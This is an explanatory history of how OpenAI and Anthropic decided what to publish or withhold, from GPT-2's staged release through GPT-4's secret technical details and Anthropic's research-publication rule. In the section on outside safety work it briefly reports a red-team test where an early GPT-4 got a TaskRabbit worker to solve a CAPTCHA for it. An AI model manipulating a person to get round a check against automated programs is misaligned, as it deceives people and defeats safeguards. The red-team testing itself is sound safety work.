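Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible people found news stories written by GPT-2. In the first studies, a person chose the best samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group, 72% of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. To compare model sizes, the researchers generated 20 continuations of a real article with each model and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the continuations from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66%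 of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

Hand-picked samples show a model's best output but are a weaker guide to how it would perform in a large automated campaign. For a second study, OpenAI therefore generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

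The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the others, but the difference between the two largest could have been due to chance. The full model still produced more of the most convincing stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine was the author. One reader of a story by the 355-million model noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

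Kreps and McCain also found that people who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which suggests that paying attention may not be enough to protect readers. The study is limited because they generated every story from one sentence on one subject and reported no score for a real article in the second survey.

OpenAI drew different conclusions from the two rounds. In August it said the results had made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said the small gain from the third model to the fourth made it more inclined to release the fourth. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about how convincing the text was and the second is about how much the fourth model added. But if a laboratory keeps applying the second kind of reasoning, a series of small increases in danger can justify releasing a very dangerous model,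 so the laboratory also needs a limit on the total risk.

### Whether software could detect it

A reliable detector would have made releasing the model much safer. OpenAI first tried a detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs. It tested the detector on equal numbers of real and generated texts, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for text from the smallest model and 74% for text from the largest. When the researchers restricted the model to the 40 most likely choices at each step, which makes its writing more predictable, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. It fell to 76% when they fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews.

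For the final release, OpenAI built a detector by adapting RoBERTa, an existing language model that analyses text rather than generating it. The detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full GPT-2. Its accuracy depended heavily on its training text, and some versions did little better than guessing on text generated with a different setting from the text they were trained on. Training on varied text solved much of that problem, but detectors trained on a small model's output did worse on a large model's.

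Because people wrote most online text in 2019, a detector with 95% accuracy could still be wrong about most of the posts it flagged. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector was right 95% of the time on both machine and human posts. It would catch 95 machine posts but also wrongly flag 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would be about 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about accounts, such as how many share an internet address.

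The Middlebury researchers found a partial solution to the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and the text it produced was mostly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector called Grover missed most of it, but almost never flagged human writing. So if Grover flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to suspect the network.

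### Misuse and replication

OpenAI watched public forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mainly for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of the first announcement had prompted much of the discussion, so its own warning may have drawn some of this attention.

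The monitoring was well suited to detecting amateurs but not the groups OpenAI considered most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, such as state-backed organisations, because those groups do not usually plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI also did not release the full model until near the end of the period, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had done so in February.

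By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, although none had released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs in late August, partly to prove that replication was possible. By then, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters.

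The February decision therefore gained about six months before somebody outside OpenAI released a comparable model. For at least the last two months of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere. But other developers copied OpenAI's caution for a while. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, which could also write fake news, and Hugging Face chose not to release some of its own models.

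### The critics' case

Many academics reacted badly from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, reported common complaints that GPT-2 was only a larger version of an existing model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to create hype. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration version, and the press took up the phrase "too dangerous to release", which OpenAI had not used in its post. The Next Web still used the phrase when the full model came out, in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

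Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point. Specialists had warned about machine-written disinformation for some time, but the public took notice only when OpenAI showed what a model could do. He was undecided about the release itself. He estimated that another organisation could reproduce GPT-2 for about $100,000, including failed attempts, in a couple of months or more, which would give people some time to prepare. But withholding the weights would do little to stop a foreign government, which could easily pay that much to influence an election, and small organisations trying to defend against such interference might not be able to afford it.

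Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, made a fuller case for release in the magazine's open letter "OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model". He distinguished technologies that destroy things from those that deceive people. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons, he argued, because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout. But deception works much less well on people who know it is possible. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did little damage because everybody had heard of it. Zhang concluded that the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its abilities widely known.

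He also doubted that the model was much of a threat. In OpenAI's best-known sample, about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He thought none of the published samples were good enough for a criminal to use directly. He had argued that the unselected samples were worse, but later wrote in a correction that he had linked to the wrong set and that the real ones were much closer to OpenAI's chosen examples.

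The Photoshop comparison works best for a single forgery that a careful reader can examine. A spammer who fills a forum with thousands of plausible comments can do harm even if everyone knows that some are fake, because people will not have time to sort them. Widespread suspicion also makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. The Cornell readers who explained away mistakes did not behave as Zhang's argument would predict, although they had not been told that a machine might have written the story.

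Zhang also objected that withholding models would harm research. Scientists had made rapid progress because they could download and improve each other's models, and he feared that others would follow OpenAI's example. Withholding also prevents outsiders from checking surprising results. He accepted that a short delay could sometimes be sensible, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Cohen, one of the two people who published the copy from Brown, argued in MIT Technology Review that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's results support only part of this. RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did, so defenders needed examples of the largest model's output, which OpenAI published in May, but not necessarily the model itself. Without the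 weights, however, they could not fine-tune the full model to find out how an attacker might evade their detectors.

### OpenAI's answer, and its later change of view

OpenAI's main reply was that it was practising for high-stakes work. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle such work, and that OpenAI had to create them because AI had none. On this view, the field was better off making its first attempt with a model that was probably not very dangerous, because mistakes would do little harm.

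Some outsiders accepted this. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model that was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Practising on a weak model may make the public pay less attention to the next warning, and headlines about a dangerous AI increased that risk.

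In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a model's apparent power. It linked this caution to its former belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, for which a laboratory could prepare only by rehearsing. It now expected gradual progress, with developers learning about safety by releasing each system and watching how people use it.

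Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left the company, disputed this history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that, according to Brundage, nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden progress. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned each time, which he considered the same approach the company now recommended. He worried that the new account would lead people at OpenAI to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before delaying anything.

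The records from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February post is about fake news and spam and does not mention a sudden leap to AGI. Clark did connect the episode with AGI, but he described it as practice for a difficult decision, and such practice would be useful whether AGI came suddenly or gradually.

### The for-profit arm and the question of motive

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. *OpenAI Under Fire*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI needed far more money to keep up with rivals such as DeepMind. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Brockman had proposed a for-profit company in 2017, so the people who announced GPT-2 very probably knew they would soon be looking for investors.

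OpenAI had no business model when it released GPT-2, according to AI Now Institute (2024), which quotes Altman telling an audience that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". A company without a business model benefits from a reputation for having built something extraordinary. The February 2019 post announcing GPT-2 ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

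OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 fits an attempt to keep the tool from spammers better than an attempt to protect a product. OpenAI sold nothing based on the model and gave it away after nine months. Withholding it also did little to hold back serious competitors, since OpenAI published a paper on the method and a company such as Google had more than enough skill and computing power to use it. The groups that lost most were those without $100,000 or an experienced team, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that staged release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate resources.

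Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. A laboratory can attract attention by calling a model dangerous and still release it later, so the eventual release is not evidence against this motive. There is some evidence against it in what OpenAI did after the February announcement. It negotiated agreements, paid for research on detectors and published results that weakened its own warning, none of which was necessary if it only wanted headlines. Safety was probably the main reason for withholding the weights, but the prospect of attention may well have affected how OpenAI announced the decision.

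The journalist Karen Hao gave a much less favourable picture of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. She had spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others. *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, reproduces her central finding that competitiveness and the need for ever more funding had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. The staff's accounts suggested an organisation "obsessed with maintaining secrecy". Many would speak only anonymously, because they lacked permission or feared retaliation.

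Musk responded by calling for more transparency, according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. Several people in the forum discussion thought Hao's tone was harsher than her evidence justified. Others agreed with her that the laboratory had led people to expect openness by calling itself OpenAI, and that its announcements were exaggerated.

Hao's interviews are useful because they come from people who had seen OpenAI from inside, some of whom took a risk by talking. They are better evidence about OpenAI's culture after it began raising private money than about the decision of February 2019. The public record contains a safety reason for that decision, and it fits what OpenAI withheld. But the interviews do describe commercial pressure towards secrecy at a time when the charter still gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less.

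## OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-4: selling access, then withholding the method, 2020 to 2023

After GPT-2, OpenAI became more closed in two steps. In 2020 it published a detailed description of its next model, GPT-3, but kept the weights private and sold access through its own servers. When it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the method secret too.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model this large could often perform a new task given a few dozen examples in its prompt, whereas earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the paper's 31 authors.

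The researchers trained eight versions of GPT-3 and listed the number of layers, internal dimensions and main training settings of each. They also gave the size of each source of training text and explained how they had filtered it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the text used in training, and Wikipedia supplied 3%. Because the researchers sampled more often from sources they considered better, training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. They also reported that they had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug had left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much.

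Outsiders could use these figures to estimate how much computation it would take to train a copy. By a common approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which works out to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, training code or training text. It also did not identify two collections of books from the internet, calling them only Books1 and Books2. A well-funded team could still have built a similar model from the paper, as with GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights over the following nine months, but it announced no such plan for GPT-3.

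### Selling access

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API that gave selected customers access to GPT-3. Four years earlier, it had told the IRS that it had no plans to help develop such products. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the launch with OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse.

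In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have benefited from the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford the API. Finally, OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the models, but it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

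Two of OpenAI's three reasons explain why it kept the weights. If anyone could download GPT-3, other companies could sell access to it without having paid for the training, and OpenAI could not stop spammers from using it. The other reason, the cost of running the model, is a good reason to offer an API, but it does not explain keeping the weights, because a developer can release the weights and still offer an API. BigScience, a research collaboration, later released the weights of BLOOM, a model of about the same size that people could also use through an API.

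OpenAI took some steps to act on the safety concerns it had cited. Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI also set up a programme for academics who wanted to study misuse and bias, but at first it admitted very few, although tens of thousands had applied.

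OpenAI's 2018 charter had listed only safety and security as reasons to publish less. OpenAI now openly gave a commercial reason as well, though it was for keeping a model private rather than keeping research secret.

### The licence to Microsoft

On September 22, 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI's own announcement that day (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" and promised that customers could keep using the API as before. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted that the licence was called exclusive although OpenAI would still offer access itself. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company would have "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Customers could send text to GPT-3 and get text back, but only Microsoft could build the underlying technology directly into its products.

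Commercial interest is a much more likely reason than fear of misuse for making Microsoft's GPT-3 licence exclusive. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and had supplied the computers that trained GPT-3, and an investor might well ask for exclusive rights. Fear of misuse could justify giving the model to Microsoft while refusing it to the public, since OpenAI could hold Microsoft to a contract. But other large companies and universities could have signed contracts too, and some of OpenAI's research partners had received GPT-2 itself in 2019 under an agreement that banned commercial use.

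### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and its success set off a race among large technology companies. By March 2023, Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, and Anthropic was offering Claude to businesses, as Silicon Republic noted in its coverage of GPT-4.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, alongside the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A technical report is a developer's own account of a new model, and it may omit how the model was built. OpenAI declined to give further details of how it had made GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

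| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Design | 96 layers, with their dimensions and the changes since GPT-2 | A "Transformer-style" model, the usual design for language models |
| Training text | Five sources, with the size and share of each and the filtering steps | Publicly available data, such as internet text, and licensed data |
| Amount of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
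| Training settings | Batch size, learning rate and others | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Computing power | Calculated for each version of the model | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI did say that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Most of the rest of the report is about what GPT-4 could do. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in about the top 10%, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also listed weaknesses, including the model's tendency to make up facts.

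One part of the GPT-4 report shows how carefully OpenAI separated results from methods. It describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. OpenAI assumed that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, depends on the computing power *C* used in training according to the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*. It fitted this formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fitted formula to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

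OpenAI argued that developers need such forecasts for safety, because forecasts let them prepare for the abilities they expect. But it did not give the fitted values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and it plotted computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, with GPT-4 set to 1. Readers could see that the method worked, but not how much computing power GPT-4 had used.

Many researchers were disappointed. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) says the report lacks "almost all of the details necessary" for understanding the model's design. Nathan Lambert, then working on open models at Hugging Face, called the report "a dud from a scientific perspective" in his review, *GPT4*. He was most annoyed that OpenAI had presented it as a scientific paper, which he called "science-washing".

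Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI wrote that OpenAI was disclosing nothing about the contents of its training set. He was exaggerating slightly, since OpenAI had named two broad kinds of data and admitted that the training text included material from two benchmarks. These disclosures help readers interpret the test scores but reveal very little about the rest of the data.

A later survey of the GPT models, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), is more favourable. It credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together, which influenced other companies. Both judgements can be right, because OpenAI told the public more about GPT-4's behaviour and risks but told researchers much less about how it was built.

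### The competitive reason and the safety reason

Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the secrecy with two reporters when GPT-4 came out. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for The Verge, Vincent quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He explained that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models became more able to cause great harm.

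Sutskever similarly told Fortune that OpenAI was being secretive mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). He again described safety as a future reason for secrecy.

These interviews are strong evidence that competition was the main motive. Sutskever, a co-founder with first-hand knowledge of the model, gave two reporters this less flattering explanation within about a day of the release. He said the secrecy could be seen as "a maturation of the field", rather than using an argument the charter left open, that OpenAI needed to protect its lead to make AI safe.

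The choice of what to withhold also fits his account. Knowing how many layers GPT-4 has would not help a spammer, and OpenAI was already selling access to the model. The missing details would mainly have helped organisations that could afford to train a similar model. Some of those might have been careless, so fear of a race could explain part of the secrecy. Kahn noted that OpenAI would not even disclose GPT-4's carbon footprint, whereas the GPT-3 paper had a section on energy use. The most likely explanation is that a competitor could use the figure to estimate the computing power.

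OpenAI had promised on its early mission page not to "keep information private for private benefit". By Sutskever's account it was now doing this, unless one argues that OpenAI's commercial success itself benefited the public.

Some observers suggested a third motive, the risk of lawsuits. Developers train language models on text from the internet, much of which is probably under copyright. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. Fear of lawsuits was at most an additional motive, since it would explain why OpenAI was vague about the training text but not why it withheld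 the model's size or hardware.

### Being wrong about openness

Vincent also asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever answered. He argued that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was eventually going to be extremely powerful.

In February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4's release, Sam Altman had made a similar admission in a note to his OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". He said OpenAI had once thought it should release everything, but now wanted to work out how to "safely share access to and benefits of the systems". He still expected it to open-source some things, and he thought society would gain enormously from understanding what was happening in AI.

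Both statements describe OpenAI's early public promises better than its founders' private plans. Their emails from 2015 and 2016 show that neither man had held quite the view he later called a mistake. They had expected to become less open as AI grew more powerful, and it was much more powerful by 2023, but in those early emails they had not planned for secrecy to protect a product.

Sutskever also conflated two kinds of openness when he answered Vincent's question about sharing research by talking about open-sourcing. OpenAI had already stopped releasing the weights of its best language models in 2020, and in 2023 it began restricting information about how it made them. The argument from danger is much stronger for withholding weights, which people can use immediately and strip of safeguards, than for withholding a general description of the training data. The argument for withholding methods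 would also become stronger if AI became so powerful that any competent copy would be dangerous, but Sutskever made that point about the future.

He predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025).

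### How GPT-3-like models spread

Secrecy about a method slows competitors only if they cannot easily work it out themselves. The best evidence on this from the period concerns GPT-3. For *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report completed in late 2022, Ben Cottier studied nine large language models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it had a similar design and its training took at least 10^23 operations, about a third of GPT-3's total.

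DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish a paper on it for another year. The first successful copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests. According to The Next Web (2022), Meta wanted to enable "reproducible and responsible research at scale", and it offered the model to researchers for non-commercial use. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but reached only 20 billion parameters.

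The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was money. Cottier estimated that OpenAI had spent about $12 million on computing power for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts, though the total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. By 2022, more efficient chips and better public software had reduced the total to about $6 million for Meta's copy. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. The next obstacle was finding people who knew how to train such large models. Getting the training text was comparatively cheap, and most of the necessary ideas were already public.

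Cottier also estimated how much the published and unpublished details mattered:

| Information | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings (published) | Saved about 8% of the computing cost of a copy, and saved EleutherAI about a month |
| Training code (withheld) | Delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks |
| A large enough set of training text, and code to prepare it (withheld) | Delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks |

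An 8% saving on Meta's $6 million is roughly half a million dollars. These effects are modest and fall mostly on small groups. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the computers. Cottier thought they had not known how useful models like GPT-3 were, or how predictably making them larger improved them. He thought that without OpenAI's papers it would have taken about six more months for anyone else to discover this, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months.

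OpenAI therefore helped its competitors most by showing that its approach worked. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models. In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design but still gave competitors this kind of help by advertising the model's exam results. Lambert remarked that GPT-4 was now much easier to reproduce because everyone knew it existed.

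The secrecy about GPT-4 may still have been useful. Cottier found that ideas were no great obstacle, but the developers of all nine models had published their main methods, so his finding is weak evidence of how great an obstacle ideas would be if developers kept them secret. One of his examples suggests that they could be a large one. In 2022 DeepMind published a better way of dividing computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Cottier estimated that this cut the computing power needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. If OpenAI had made a discovery of that importance while building GPT-4, keeping it secret could have protected a real lead.

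Withholding the weights kept GPT-3 from the many people who could have run the model but not trained it. Training such a model cost millions of dollars, but Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run one independently. He estimated that someone with a copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million words for about $240 of computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour, which a government or a rich political campaign could easily afford. On these figures, OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights in 2020 did more to prevent misuse than its decision to withhold the method in 2023.

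OpenAI had also gained time by delaying publication. Cottier estimated that it could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both laboratories seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought the delays had probably slowed imitators significantly.

His estimates are rough, with many spanning a factor of ten, and he generalised from a few models of one kind. But a few months before OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, he put a 70% probability on Google, DeepMind and OpenAI becoming more closed about their language models. He expected them to do so to keep their technical lead, protect commercial secrets, avoid regulators' attention, and reduce misuse and the bad publicity it would bring. He considered greater secrecy beneficial overall because he wanted to slow the arrival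 of very powerful AI and limit the number of developers competing to build it.

### Outside safety work on GPT-4

Critics of the GPT-4 report thought secrecy would make AI less safe by preventing outsiders from studying it properly. Schmidt told Vincent that people needed to know what a model had been trained on to judge where it would fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car and said he would not trust one that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to keep business secrets but thought it was setting a bad precedent. He asked how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong.

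Sutskever agreed that this argument had merit and that it would be good for more people to study the models. He said OpenAI had given certain academic and research institutions access for that reason. OpenAI had also published a system card with the report, covering risks such as disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and people's overreliance on the model. Outside specialists had tried to make GPT-4 behave dangerously before its release, and OpenAI described what they found and how it had responded. In one test, an early version of the model persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. OpenAI also released Evals, its software for testing models, so that others could create their own tests.

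Lambert thought the system card was one of the best things OpenAI had released and a useful guide for anyone testing their own product. But he considered the choice of testers heavily biased towards OpenAI's outlook. They came from fields such as AI alignment, cybersecurity and international security. He wanted to see ethicists included who might have challenged OpenAI's assumptions, and people such as teachers, whose work the model would disrupt first.

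OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 hindered some kinds of safety research more than others. Testers could find out whether the model would explain how to make a weapon by asking it, without knowing its size or reading its training text. Finding out why it failed was much harder. If it gave bad medical advice, for example, researchers with only API access could not search the training text for the same errors. Outsiders also had to trust OpenAI's own checks that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers to its exams.

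Altman's essay partly supports the critics. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that researchers without full access to such models were at a disadvantage. He also argued that progress in safety is closely linked to progress in capabilities. If he was right, a company that hides its capabilities research will find it hard to publish all of its safety research.

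In the same essay, Altman wrote that it was important for laboratories like OpenAI to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI repeated its commitment to auditing and said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI did not name these parties or set a date, and it would still decide for itself what to publish.

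Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to that last point. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, but that people were right to worry about a few companies gaining so much power. She wanted agreed rules for such decisions and a larger role for independent bodies in assessing a model's risks and judging whether its developer should release it.

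## Anthropic's rule: publish safety research, hold back capabilities research, 2021 to 2026

On March 8, 2023, six days before OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, a long essay on its strategy. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. The essay divides the company's research into three kinds and explains in a few sentences what it kept secret and why.

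| Kind of research | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI systems better at any sort of task | More efficient language models; better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Find ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); Constitutional AI; automated searches for a model's failures |
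| Alignment science | Find out whether models really behave as intended, and whether today's methods will work on stronger ones | Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model computes internally; tracing answers back to training data |

Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". OpenAI, by contrast, had held back GPT-2 because spammers might misuse it. Under Anthropic's rule, a method can be too dangerous to publish if it would help other developers build stronger models sooner, even if no criminal could use it. Keeping such methods secret would also make commercial sense.

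The word "generally" allows exceptions. Anthropic also did not promise to publish everything in the other two categories. It said only that it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research.

Anthropic feared rapid progress but did capabilities research because it believed that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. But if the most careful developers were too cautious, they would be studying systems far behind the best ones. Keeping capabilities research private was a way to have strong models without helping everyone else build them. This works only if the research does not leak and the models themselves do not push rivals to move faster.

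### Findings that are both safety and capabilities research

The hardest case for the rule is RLHF, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4. The developer trains one model on people's ratings to predict which answers they will prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well with that model. In April 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed paper on the method, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, together with their data on people's preferences. The training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised large models' scores on nearly all of them, which makes it capabilities research as well by Anthropic's definition.

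In its 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that RLHF was nevertheless safety research. It said its later safety work, including Constitutional AI, would not have been possible without RLHF. It also said the method made models more honest and easier to correct, so they could help with further safety research. Anthropic added that if safety training also made models more valuable, other developers would have a reason to invest in such training.

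The commercial value of RLHF is a benefit for safety in the last argument, but it also encourages companies to build and sell models faster, which the rule was supposed to prevent. Anthropic's paper probably made little difference to this, since OpenAI had published its own version of the method earlier that year.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces much of the human feedback used in training with feedback from a model. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. An AI system then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and the developer trains the model on those judgements. In one essay, Anthropic classed the method as alignment capabilities and also cited its reduced need for human feedback as an early sign that AI was beginning to speed up AI research. By its own account, then,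 Anthropic had published a technique that contributed to the acceleration it wanted to avoid.

Other researchers can use interpretability findings too, though interpretability seems further from the product. Anthropic's interpretability team had found a mechanism that seemed to account for much of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In early 2023 a group at Stanford published Hyena, a language model design that was supposed to handle much longer texts with less computing power than the usual design. The group credited interpretability research, including Anthropic's, with inspiring some of its design choices. If Anthropic had designed Hyena, its rule would have been a reason to keep the design private.

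One reader raised the Hyena example soon after the essay appeared and suggested keeping more interpretability research private. The reader also saw a tension in how Anthropic treated RLHF. Anthropic had held Claude back, and much of Claude's usefulness came from such training, so the reader thought Anthropic should perhaps sometimes hold back the training methods too.

An Anthropic researcher replied that the company did not regard any whole area of research as safe to publish. It judged each release separately, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review for difficult cases. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considered safe to publish.

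The three categories are therefore only a starting point, and Anthropic makes the final decision privately. This review is more sensible than sorting papers by subject, because it can catch a safety paper with dangerous side effects. It is also harder to check, since outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic held back a paper because it would speed up progress or because it would help a competitor.

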